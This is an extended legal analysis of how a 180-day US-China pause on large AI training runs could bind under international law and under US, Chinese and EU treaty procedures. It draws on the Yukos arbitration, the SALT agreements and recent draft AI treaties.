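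In the 2000s, Russian authorities broke up the oil company Yukos through tax claims and forced sales. Its majority shareholders began arbitration under the treaty in 2005. Russia objected that its law did not allow arbitrators to decide such disputes between investors and the state, and that the treaty's arbitration clause had therefore never applied to it.

The arbitrators rejected this in 2009. They read Article 45 as applying the treaty provisionally either in full or not at all, and asked only whether Russian law permitted the provisional application of treaties in general. It did, so the whole treaty applied, including the arbitration clause. In July 2014 they awarded the shareholders the $50 billion.

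The arbitration had its legal seat in The Hague, so Russia challenged the awards in the Dutch courts. In April 2016 the Hague District Court set them aside. It read "to the extent" as requiring each article to be checked separately against Russian law, and found that Russian law provided no basis for this type of arbitration.

The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2020. It held that an article was exempt from provisional application only if Russian law prohibited applying that kind of article provisionally. A difference between the treaty and ordinary Russian law was not enough. The court also found that the arbitration clause did not conflict with Russian law. Russia's own Constitutional Court disagreed that December, holding that the government could not have accepted the clause without parliament. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's arguments about provisional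 application in November 2021, and in October 2025 it dismissed Russia's last appeal, which concerned alleged fraud.

Russia gave notice in August 2009 that it would not become a party. This ended provisional application two months later, but the treaty protected existing investments for another 20 years.

Suppose the follow-up pause treaty applied from signature "to the extent consistent with each country's laws", and no US statute let the government stop a private training run. Under the arbitrators' reading, the limit would bind the United States as long as US law allowed provisional application at all, but the United States might have no obligations under the District Court's reading. The Yukos shareholders waited 12 years after the arbitrators' first ruling for a final answer on what the clause meant, far longer than a 180-day pause would last.

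### What the draft AI treaties leave out

Draft AI treaties deal mainly with chips, thresholds and inspections. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The agreement would have unlimited duration, and a state would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw. None of the fifteen articles is devoted to signature, ratification or entry into force, or to what states owe each other before the agreement enters into force.

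The date of entry into force matters a good deal in such a plan. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives each state 120 days from that date to move its large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. Its drafters acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law". If the treaty did not specify how it enters into force, every negotiating state would have to consent before the 120 days began, so one reluctant state could keep them from ever starting.

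The 2025 draft partly discourages companies from rushing to train models before it enters into force. Any further training of a model that existed before then counts as "post-training", which the draft caps at 10^23 operations. A company could hurry to finish a very large model while legislatures debated, but it could do little to improve it afterwards. It could probably still use the model, since the agreement aims to preserve access to existing AI.

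MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026, calls the states bound by the agreement "signatories". This is accurate if signature is enough to bind a state, but if the agreement requires ratification, a state that has only signed owes no more than the Article 18 duty. Both documents sketch a gradual path in which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs before negotiating limits. The two countries could keep exchanging these notices during ratification, and a duty to notify should be easier to approve at home than a ban.

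*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional pause. Developers could train large models under audit, but if government AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that its development paused. The paper cites other researchers' view that ratifying treaties is infeasible in the short to medium term, but its recommended provisions do not cover signature, ratification, entry into force or interim duties.

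This gap could be worse for a conditional treaty than for a fixed cap, because the dangerous model might appear while the treaty was awaiting ratification. A safety institute could publish a finding that the model was dangerous, but no state would yet have a treaty obligation to act on it. Scholefield and colleagues recommend steps that countries could take at home first, including security audits and reporting rules for cloud companies. Governments could also provisionally apply the article on pausing and the audits that trigger it.

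### When the limits should end

Proposals also differ on how long a limit should last. Scher and colleagues want theirs to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They leave the exact conditions open but suggest some signs that this point has been reached, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

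Older treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause that has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for ending for that reason. The treaties mainly regulate how a state may leave when the purpose has not been achieved.

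Each possible condition for ending the limits has a weakness. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has expired, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies can spend the time preparing to race again. If the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep them could deliberately cause accidents. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments may be unwilling to let it decide.

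Finke recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on its proposals by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts building one.

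Four months is two-thirds the length of the 180-day example pause, and the 12 months in MIRI's draft is twice its length, so neither would suit it. A fixed end date is probably the best choice for such a short pause, despite Finke's objection, because 180 days is too little time to set up an organisation and agree on tests. The limit would lapse on day 181 unless the governments had extended it or begun to apply the follow-up treaty provisionally.

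### A clause that binds from signature

The simplest way to make the example pause binding from the first day is to state that it enters into force on signature. If the governments also want their legislatures to have a say through ratification, they could use provisional application instead:

> This Agreement is subject to ratification. Until it enters into force, both countries shall apply the limit on training runs provisionally, as a legal obligation, from signature. Neither country may rely on its domestic law to reduce this obligation. Either country may end provisional application by giving 30 days' written notice, during which the limit continues to apply. The limit ends in any case 180 days after signature.

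Without the notice period, either country could leave at once. Thirty days gives the other government time to warn its companies, but is too short to finish a training run of 10^27 operations on the 100,000 chips assumed earlier.

Ratification usually gives a legislature the chance to refuse before the country takes on the main obligations. Under this clause, the limit would bind at signature, and a 180-day pause might expire before the legislature voted. A government that wanted to respect its own constitution would therefore need to obtain whatever domestic approval the limit required before it signed. It would also need the legal power to stop a company's training run on the day it signed. If existing law already provided both, the clause would add little difficulty. If not, the government would have to go to the legislature first, and the public debate would give companies time to start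 large runs early.

A government could avoid most of that problem by promising to apply the limit only "as far as its laws allow", but the other side would not know how far the limit applied. The trade agreement between the European Union and South Korea, another of the International Law Commission's examples, is a possible model for a compromise. Its provisional application began only after both sides had notified each other that they had completed their own procedures. A pause with this rule would start later, and companies might use the delay to begin runs above the limit. The governments could discourage this by agreeing that, once the pause started, companies would have to stop any such run that had begun after signature.

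## What United States law requires

Before signing a pause that takes effect immediately, a US president would need to know whether Congress had to approve it first. The president has four routes: a treaty approved by the Senate, an agreement approved by both houses of Congress, an agreement based on the president's own powers, or a non-binding document. The routes differ in who can block the commitment at home and who can undo it later.

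### Treaties approved by the Senate

Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. The House of Representatives has no vote. The Supreme Court wrote in 1890 that the treaty power extends to any matter "which is properly the subject of negotiation with a foreign country" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2001), so an AI pause would be a suitable subject for a treaty.

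The Senate sometimes acts quickly. In 1972 it approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union ten weeks after the signing. But it did not approve New START, signed in April 2010, until that December.

Few US international agreements go through the Senate's two-thirds vote. By a count from the 2010s, the United States had ratified about 1,100 treaties since 1789 and concluded more than 18,500 executive agreements, which are binding but made without that vote. From 2021 to 2024 the Senate approved only a handful of treaties, including NATO membership for Finland and Sweden, limits on refrigerant gases and a tax treaty with Chile.

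Leaving a treaty is much easier than making one. The Constitution does not cover withdrawal, and during the 20th century it became normal for presidents to end treaties alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Members of Congress sued when President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, but in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed without deciding who was right. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without its approval, the first such law for any treaty. But the Justice Department had claimed in 2020 that only the president may decide on withdrawal. Senators could try to protect a pause treaty with a similar law, but nobody knows whether a court would enforce it.

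### Agreements approved by both houses

A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary law, passed by a simple majority in each house and signed by the president. In the Senate, though, opponents can usually prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it, which is still fewer than the 67 a treaty may need.

Congress can approve an agreement before or after the president signs it, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains. It can also pass laws that require the president to submit the text and wait. Under some of these laws, the agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The CLOUD Act, which authorises agreements on sharing electronic data with countries that protect privacy, gives Congress 180 days to object. A waiting period of that length would not work for a 180-day pause, because it would last as long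 as the pause itself.

Approval in advance would suit a pause much better than approval after signing. Congress could authorise the president to accept temporary limits on AI training for up to a stated period, provided the other country accepted them too. The president could then bind the United States on the day of signing. Congress has passed no such law. Without one, the president would have to sign first and ask for approval afterwards, or wait for Congress to act before signing.

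A later president could probably withdraw from this kind of agreement in the same way as from a treaty. But if Congress had also written the training limit into US law, the limit would still bind American companies after withdrawal, until Congress changed the law or the law expired.

### Agreements on the president's authority alone

A sole executive agreement can bind the United States within a day because it requires no vote in Congress. A later president can end it just as quickly, unless its text sets a notice period. It is hard to know which subjects such an agreement may cover.

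The State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual allows such agreements on matters within the president's constitutional authority if they are consistent with legislation. Its chapter *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) lists four sources of that authority: the president represents the country abroad, receives ambassadors and recognises governments, commands the armed forces, and must ensure that the laws are carried out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has recently cited the president's constitutional powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, the agreement creating the Board of Peace, and several economic agreements in the Indo-Pacific. The department did not explain in detail why those powers were sufficient.

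The Supreme Court's main ruling on these agreements, *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), arose from the Iran hostage crisis. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, was suing Iran to collect about $3.4 million for studying the site of a planned nuclear power plant. In January 1981 President Carter agreed to end such lawsuits in American courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. In return, Iran released 52 American hostages. The company argued that the president had no power to end its lawsuit.

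The court ruled for the government that July. An emergency-powers statute allowed the president to release Iranian property that American courts had frozen. No statute specifically allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, so the court relied on past practice. Presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952. Congress knew this and had passed laws to help distribute the money, which the court took as acceptance of the practice. The company could also still take its claim to the tribunal. The court stressed that its decision was narrow and did not give presidents unlimited power to settle claims.

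This reasoning gives less support to an AI pause. Presidents have no comparable record of restricting private research through executive agreements, so Congress has had no such practice to accept. A government lawyer might cite the long history of informal arms restraint, but most of those promises concerned weapons that the government controlled.

The president's position would also depend on what Congress had done. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) sets out the framework the Supreme Court applies, which comes from a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. Jackson called the area in between a "zone of twilight". In *Dames & Moore* the court described this as a spectrum and added that Congress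 can hardly anticipate every international crisis in detail. A president who agreed to a pause days after an AI disaster would therefore have a better argument than one who agreed to the same text after a year of routine talks.

Limiting a pause to 180 days does not give the president authority to agree to it without the Senate, though it may make an executive agreement more acceptable politically. A document in the Ford Library quotes Chief Justice Roger Taney, who borrowed a distinction from the 18th-century jurist Emer de Vattel between treaties, which last for a considerable time, and agreements on "temporary matters". This distinction does not show that a short pause can bypass the Senate. Taney's 1840 opinion was about whether Vermont could hand over a fugitive to Canada, so it did not address the president's power to act without the Senate. Vattel's temporary matters were also ones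 that a single act completes, such as a payment, while a pause requires both countries to keep performing for 180 days.

### Non-binding documents

A president can make a political commitment without a vote in Congress, which usually cannot prevent it in advance. The State Department treats making such commitments as part of the president's power to represent the country abroad. It relied on that power in June 2026 for the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding with Iran, and has also done so for a multilateral "Political Understanding" on the responsible military use of AI.

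A later president can abandon such a document without breaking international law, as the United States did with the 2015 Iran deal. Congress can also undermine it. In 1908 Japan agreed informally to limit the emigration of labourers to the United States, on the understanding that the United States would not pass a discriminatory law excluding Japanese citizens. Congress passed such a law in 1924, and the agreement ended. Similarly, a president who promised a political pause could not stop Congress from passing a law protecting companies' right to train models.

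### Reporting to Congress

Until recently, Congress had no general right to see non-binding documents. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send it only the texts of binding executive agreements, within 60 days after they took effect. Under amendments passed in 2022 and effective since September 2023, the department must report every month on the previous month's agreements, including those signed but not yet in force, and explain the legal authority for each. The same duties apply to "qualifying" non-binding instruments.

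A non-binding instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy. Under the department's regulation, the factors include its importance to relations with another country, its effect on the rights of people in the United States, whether it requires changes to US law, and public interest in it. Several of these factors would apply to a pause with China.

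An instrument also qualifies if the chair or the senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this rule to request the text of the arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department supplied it in its report the following month.

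The Act exempts non-binding instruments that take effect under authorities the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies rely on. The exemption would not cover a pause that the Treasury negotiated and the Commerce Department carried out. If the Defense Department concluded a parallel understanding about its own models under its own authorities, Congress might never receive it.

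Officials must write down the substance of a binding oral agreement, but the Act has no explicit rule for nonbinding oral promises. The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting might therefore leave no text for Congress to read.

Reporting informs Congress but does not delay the agreement. If the president signed the example pause in early March, the text would be due in April. The public might wait longer, because the department has up to 120 days, which is two-thirds of a 180-day pause, to publish an instrument after it takes effect. The department does not always meet its deadlines. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the department make its reports more complete and timely. The publisher of the website Lawfare has sued over late and missing publications, and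 on 31 August 2026 a federal court allowed most of the case to proceed.

### Circular 175

The State Department also has an older set of internal controls, the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 circular. Nobody may negotiate a significant international agreement, or hold exploratory discussions about one, until the secretary of state or an authorised officer has given written approval. Signing requires separate permission. Officials can request both permissions at once, but they must clear any substantive change to the draft before agreeing to it.

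The request is a memorandum with the draft text and a legal analysis by the department's lawyers attached, and other interested agencies must see it. Officials must also explain how they will consult Congress. If carrying out the agreement would require a significant new regulation, as an AI pause well might, they must first consult the White House budget office. The procedure also applies to agreements that another department makes in its own name.

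If the lawyers conclude that more than one route is constitutional, they consider eight factors before choosing. For an AI pause, these factors favour different routes. The pause's short duration and the need to act promptly favour an executive agreement. But the pause would affect the whole nation, might conflict with state laws, and might need new legislation to carry it out, all of which favour involving Congress. The lawyers must also consider past practice for similar agreements and which route Congress prefers.

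These are the executive branch's own rules, so a president can waive them or order officials to move faster. Breaking them would be very unlikely to release the United States from its promise to China. They are useful because they require a lawyer to write down, before the signing, whether the text is binding and where the power to make it comes from.

### Is a training cap a limit on armaments?

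One statute could rule out a sole executive agreement. Under section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, no action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or with further legislation. Congress passed the original version in 1961, when it created an arms control agency, and added the words "militarily significant" in 1994.

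One can reasonably argue that the section covers a cap on AI training. Frontier models can find and exploit software flaws, which makes them useful for cyberattacks, and in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to four of the leading developers. A cap on all large training runs in the United States would also prevent the armed forces from training a larger model themselves or buying a new one from an American company. It should not matter that private companies build the models. If the president agreed that no American company would build missiles for six months, that would clearly limit the country's armaments. A six-month cap could also be militarily significant, since six months is long enough to train a new generation of models.

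On the other side, "armaments" ordinarily means weapons, and most people use frontier models for writing, programming and research. Computers, satellites and engines also have military uses, but an agreement about any of them would not automatically limit armaments. Another section of the same chapter, on information that agencies must give the secretary of state, mentions "technology with potential military application". Congress could therefore have included general technology in section 2573(b) but did not use such words there. During a pause, the armed forces could also keep using every model they already had.

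A government lawyer could argue that the section doesn't apply to sole executive agreements, because these rest on the Constitution and not on any "Act". The 1961 version used the phrase "any other law", which is arguably broader. But under this reading, the president could avoid Congress by claiming less statutory support for an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the section's purpose. Even if this reading were correct, a court might still treat the section as evidence that Congress opposes such agreements.

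The section probably does not apply to a general commercial cap, but the argument for that reading is weaker if the agreement expressly covers military training runs. The example pause does not mention military runs, but "neither country will permit" large runs would naturally include those of its own armed forces. Exempting them would reduce the legal risk in the United States but make the pause much less attractive to China, which could not tell from outside whether a military data centre was training a model for general use.

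The label also matters because section 2574 gives the secretary of state primary responsibility for arms control negotiations, under the president's direction. If the talks count as arms control, the Treasury secretary's leading role in them becomes harder to explain.

Courts often refuse to hear disputes over foreign policy powers, mostly because they think Congress and the president should settle the question or because the people suing cannot show the personal harm needed to sue. A company that the government had ordered to stop a training run could show such harm by pointing to a direct loss, like Dames & Moore, and ask a court whether the president's agreement was lawful. The court might still leave that question to Congress and the president.

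### From SALT I to SALT II

The United States has used nearly all of these routes for a single set of limits. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date and went to the Senate. The Interim Agreement, which limited missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller agreement, went to both houses of Congress.

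The Interim Agreement largely froze the two arsenals. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. Neither side could start building more fixed launchers after 1 July. According to the negotiating record in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the delegations agreed that launchers already under active construction could be completed. The example pause leaves open whether training runs that began the day before it could also be completed.

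The negotiators also agreed on how both sides would act before ratification. On 6 May the Soviet delegation offered to observe both agreements from the date of signature. The American delegation accepted on 20 May, on the understanding that neither side would do anything the agreements would prohibit unless one of them announced that it would not proceed with ratification or approval. This standstill was broader than the duty not to defeat a signed treaty's purpose, because it covered every prohibited action. But Congress had not yet approved anything, so it is safest to treat the standstill as a political commitment.

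Congress took four months to approve the agreement. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the limits left the Soviet Union with more missiles, and the Senate added a request that any future treaty not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. The House accepted the Senate's changes by 308 votes to 4 on 25 September, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* (1972). President Richard Nixon signed the joint resolution, Public Law 92-448 (1972), on 30 September, and the agreement entered into force on 3 October. The resulting legal obligation on the United States rested on an ordinary law. Either country could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

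The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977 without a replacement. Shortly beforehand, each government had announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the limits as long as the other showed similar restraint. The State Department and Michael Glennon, counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, both concluded that the statements were not an international agreement. Glennon argued, among other things, that the two sides had not bargained over an exchange of promises and did not intend to make an agreement. The conclusion is open to question, since each statement depended on the other side's conduct, and the Congressional Research Service notes that parallel declarations can sometimes amount to an agreement. But it was convenient for both governments, since a binding extension would have needed approval under the 1961 arms control statute, whereas the limits now rested on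 a political commitment alone.

Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It would have capped each side at 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and later at 2,250. Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he asked the majority leader on 3 January 1980 to delay the debate. The Senate never voted. The United States still had a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Later in 1980, Carter went further and announced that the country would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did.

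President Ronald Reagan opposed the SALT II treaty. His administration held that the legal duty had ended in 1981, when it made clear that it would not ratify, and that only a political commitment remained. In May 1982 Reagan nevertheless promised not to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985 but kept the promise. In December 1985 he decided to keep observing the agreements even after the treaty's end date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*.

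Reagan gave up the policy in May 1986, saying that future decisions about American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and not on the SALT limits. That November the United States exceeded one of those limits by deploying another bomber equipped with cruise missiles. The decisions by Carter and Reagan to begin observing the unratified treaty, and by Reagan to stop, did not require a vote in Congress.

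The two governments therefore observed SALT limits for about 14 years, although the Interim Agreement was in force for only five of them. This suggests that a short binding agreement can establish limits that both sides keep respecting after it expires. But the president could keep the United States within those limits by not deploying more of the government's own missiles. An AI pause would restrict companies that may want to continue development, and whether the president has the power to stop them is a separate question of domestic law.

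### Taking the example pause through the four routes

Sending the example pause to the Senate as a treaty would give it a secure legal basis, but the pause could not take effect on signature. Even if approval were as quick as it was for the ABM Treaty, companies would have about ten weeks to start new runs before the pause began. If approval took as long as it did for New START, the wait would be longer than the pause itself.

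Approval by both houses after signature would need fewer votes in the Senate but might not be faster. Congress completed its approval of the Interim Agreement 127 days after the signing. A run of 10^27 operations takes about 116 days on the 100,000 chips assumed earlier, so a company could start one on the day of the signing and finish it before Congress approved the pause, even if Congress acted as quickly as it did then. The governments could agree on a standstill in the meantime, as they did in 1972, but it would help only if the companies complied or the president already had the power to stop them.

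The pause would work as written if Congress had authorised it beforehand. The authorising law could also state that it satisfies section 2573(b), which would remove the doubt about armaments, and it could empower an agency to enforce the limit. This is the best route for a binding pause, but it requires Congress to act before anybody knows the final terms. Congress would probably want to set the maximum length and the minimum conditions for verification itself.

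Without such a law, the president could sign the two pages as a sole executive agreement. The government would argue that the pause is short, that it concerns relations with a foreign power and that it does not limit armaments. An affected company would reply that *Dames & Moore* relied on a long practice that Congress had accepted, and that no such practice exists for AI. The company would have a strong case if the government had no other legal basis for its order. Even if the company won, the United States might remain bound by its promise to China.

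The fourth route is the easiest to defend domestically. The president could announce the pause as a political understanding and report it to Congress the following month. Section 2573(b) would not apply, because the text would not "obligate" the United States to do anything. But the next president could abandon the pause immediately after taking office.

If the two pages stayed as they are, the State Department would have to decide whether they were binding when it reported them. Its lawyers would be tempted to call the pause non-binding, since this avoids the armaments question and the doubts about the president's power. But the wording suggests a binding agreement, and China would not have to accept a label that the United States chose after the signing. The American negotiators should therefore choose the legal route before they agree on the wording.

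## What Chinese and European Union law require

Chinese negotiators would also have to choose a domestic procedure before signing. China's constitution divides treaty-making among three bodies. The State Council, the central government under the premier, concludes treaties and agreements with other countries. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify or end "treaties and important agreements". The president then carries out that decision.

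China's constitution does not define "important agreements". The main rules are in the National People's Congress's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), and the State Council added detailed measures that took effect in January 2023.

### Three levels of approval in China

Under the 1990 law, these agreements need ratification by decision of the Standing Committee:

- treaties of friendship and cooperation, peace treaties and similar treaties "of a political nature"
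- agreements on territory and boundaries
- agreements on judicial assistance and extradition
- agreements whose terms are inconsistent with Chinese law
- agreements that the parties have made subject to ratification
- other agreements subject to ratification, a category the law leaves open

Some other agreements need only the State Council's approval, because the State Council requires it or the parties agreed to it. The rest need no approval after signing. The responsible department files them with the State Council, or registers them with the foreign ministry if the department signed in its own name.

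The State Council has control before signing even over agreements that only need to be filed for the record, because it normally has to approve the Chinese draft of any agreement made in the name of the country or the government. If the talks change that draft substantially, the negotiators must bring it back to the State Council.

The steps China must follow to leave an agreement are similar to those for joining one. If the Standing Committee had decided to ratify a pause, the Chinese government would have to return to it before withdrawing, whereas a US president can normally withdraw alone.

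According to China's State Council, the 2023 measures list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee. China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022) explains that the measures also set deadlines for steps such as signing and filing. If a treaty concerns diplomacy and defence, or has to cover the whole country, the State Council notifies the governments of Hong Kong and Macao that the treaty will apply there. American negotiators would be wise to name both territories in a pause agreement, since a data centre in Hong Kong could easily cause a dispute.

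### Who may sign for China

China's premier and foreign minister can sign any treaty without full powers. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an ambassador can also sign agreements with the host country without full powers, and a minister can sign agreements in the ministry's own name. The rule for ambassadors gives them more authority than the Vienna Convention does. The Chinese list omits vice-premiers and the president, although under international law the president doesn't need full powers.

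A 1990 Chinese law requires a vice-premier to have full powers, signed by the premier or the foreign minister, before signing the example pause. If Vice-Premier He signed without them, China could cite the law as evidence that it had never intended to dispense with full powers. The United States could hardly claim that the rule was hidden, because China's foreign ministry publishes the law with an English translation.

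A minister could more easily sign a narrower agreement. For example, the science and technology minister might agree with the US Commerce Department to exchange notices of large training runs. But a ministry must first go to the State Council if the matter is of major importance or also falls within other departments' powers. A cap on training would meet both conditions, the second because several Chinese bodies share responsibility for AI.

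### The Communist Party's role

Article 5 of the National People's Congress's *Foreign Relations Law* (2023) places China's foreign affairs under the "centralised, unified leadership" of the Communist Party. The law makes a central leading body responsible for foreign policy decisions and coordination. That body is the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi heads. Tang's *Introductory Note to Foreign Relations Law of the People's Republic of China* describes the law as a comprehensive framework intended to clarify the principles guiding the country's foreign relations.

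The treaty measures require officials to report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests in fields such as politics, the economy or security. A treaty halting frontier training would almost certainly involve such interests.

Scholars of Chinese politics generally think the Party leadership decides matters this important and state bodies then give its decisions legal form. If so, a vote in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress is a much smaller obstacle than one in the US Senate. But a signature does not guarantee ratification. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has still not ratified it.

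The Party's role does not change who can bind China internationally, so a pause could bind China even if American officials could not verify that the Central Committee had approved it.

### The example pause under Chinese law

Two categories in the 1990 law could require ratification of the example pause. The pause might count as a treaty of a political nature, because it would limit a strategic technology by agreement with a rival power. But the law's examples are friendship and peace treaties, which shape the whole relationship between two countries, and a 180-day technical limit is rather different. The pause would also need ratification if its terms were inconsistent with Chinese law. A statute that gave companies a right to train models would create an inconsistency, but one that encouraged AI research in general terms probably wouldn't.

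If the pause did need ratification, the clause making it effective at once would be a problem, because the Standing Committee decides after signature. The committee normally meets every two months, so a pause that waited for its next meeting could start up to two months late.

More probably, the State Council would approve the draft, the vice-premier would sign with full powers, and officials would file the agreement for the record. The pause could then start on the day of signing. This classification would suit both governments at the time, but Chinese lawyers might later argue that the pause had been a political treaty. The category of political treaty is so vague that the misclassification would hardly be manifest to the United States.

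The 1990 law has no provision on provisional application. The United Nations' *Materials on the Provisional Application of Treaties* (2023) cover the practice of about 50 countries, including the United States and Russia, but have no entry for China. China may still apply treaties provisionally, so American negotiators should ask their counterparts which body has approved any provisional application clause.

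The 1990 law also makes the Chinese text of a two-country treaty as authoritative as the other side's text, though the parties may agree that a third language prevails if the two differ. The Chinese wording of "will permit" would therefore matter as much as the English. A Chinese verb that clearly expressed a duty would make it harder to read the pause as a political understanding. The 1990 law covers only treaties, agreements and other documents of that nature, so it would not apply to a purely political document.

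### The European Union's procedure

The European Union is not part of the example pause, but the two governments might want it to join so that companies could not simply move their training runs to European data centres. Article 218 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets out how the Union makes international agreements:

1. The European Commission, the Union's executive, recommends opening talks. For agreements mainly about foreign and security policy, the Union's foreign policy chief does this instead.
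2. The Council, in which ministers from the 27 member states vote, authorises the talks and can give the negotiator instructions.
3. Once the text is ready, the Council authorises someone to sign it. The same decision can provide for provisional application.
4. The European Parliament votes on whether to consent. It has this right for several kinds of agreement, including those in fields where it makes laws jointly with the Council.
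5. The Council concludes the agreement, which allows the Union to ratify it.

The Council usually decides by qualified majority, based on both the number of states in favour and their population. Some fields, including foreign and security policy, require unanimity, according to the Institute for Government's *UK–EU future relationship*. Agreements that the Union concludes bind its institutions and all its member states.

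### When the Commission signed alone

On 23 September 1991 Leon Brittan, a vice-president of the Commission, signed an agreement with the US government on how the two sides would apply their competition laws, which took effect on signature. France sued, with support from Spain and the Netherlands, arguing that only the Council could conclude such an agreement. The Commission replied that the agreement was an administrative arrangement that required no change in either side's laws, and that the only consequence of a breach would be its termination. The Commission also relied on its own power to enforce competition law within the European Community, the Union's predecessor.

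In *France v Commission* (1994), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's act of concluding an agreement with another country. The court held that the Commission's power to make decisions on a subject within the Community did not include power to make agreements with other countries on it, and that past practice could not override the treaty. By the same reasoning, the Commission's powers over large models under the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, would not allow it to promise the United States a training cap.

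The Court also held, however, that the agreement bound the Community internationally. If the Commission failed to perform it, the Community could be liable to the United States. The Council and the Commission corrected the defect under Community law in 1995 by approving the agreement together. A Commission signature on a pause could likewise leave the Union with obligations to the United States and China that the Commission had no power to accept. But foreign governments might find it harder to claim they did not know the Commission lacked that power, now that the Court has published its ruling.

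The second case involved a text that both sides agreed was not binding. In 2013 the Commission negotiated an addendum to an earlier memorandum with Switzerland. The Swiss government agreed to negotiate a contribution of 45 million francs for Croatia, which had just joined the Union. The Council had asked the Commission to hold the talks but had not authorised anyone to sign the result. Two members of the Commission signed it in November despite objections from member states. The Commission argued that it could sign a political text without further approval if the text followed a position the Council had already taken.

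In *Council v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that permission to negotiate a text does not include permission to sign it, even if the text is not binding. Nobody can know the final wording when talks open, so the Union has to assess whether the finished text still serves its interests before anyone signs. The Court treated that assessment as policy-making, which belongs to the Council. It annulled the Commission's decision to sign but kept the decision's effects in place until a new one replaced it, because an abrupt end might have damaged relations with Switzerland.

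The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016) concludes that the Council must explicitly authorise both the opening of talks on a non-binding text and its signature. The ruling clearly supports the requirement for signature. The requirement for opening talks is more of an inference, drawn by lawyers for the Council, which had won the case. Still, the Commission's president could not sign even the political version of the example pause for the Union without the Council's approval, whereas a US president needs no vote to make a political commitment.

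### Ratifying the Framework Convention on AI

The Union has recently taken an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, through the whole procedure. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. It sets general principles for protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit the size of training runs.

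The Council of the European Union authorised talks on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence in November 2022, and the negotiators initialled the text in May 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024). The vote on signing took about two days because the governments voted in writing. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) records 24 delegations in favour on 28 August. Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová represented the Union at the signing in Vilnius on 5 September, according to EEAS's *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024). The signature was subject to conclusion, the Union's equivalent of ratification, and the Council's decision did not provide for provisional application.

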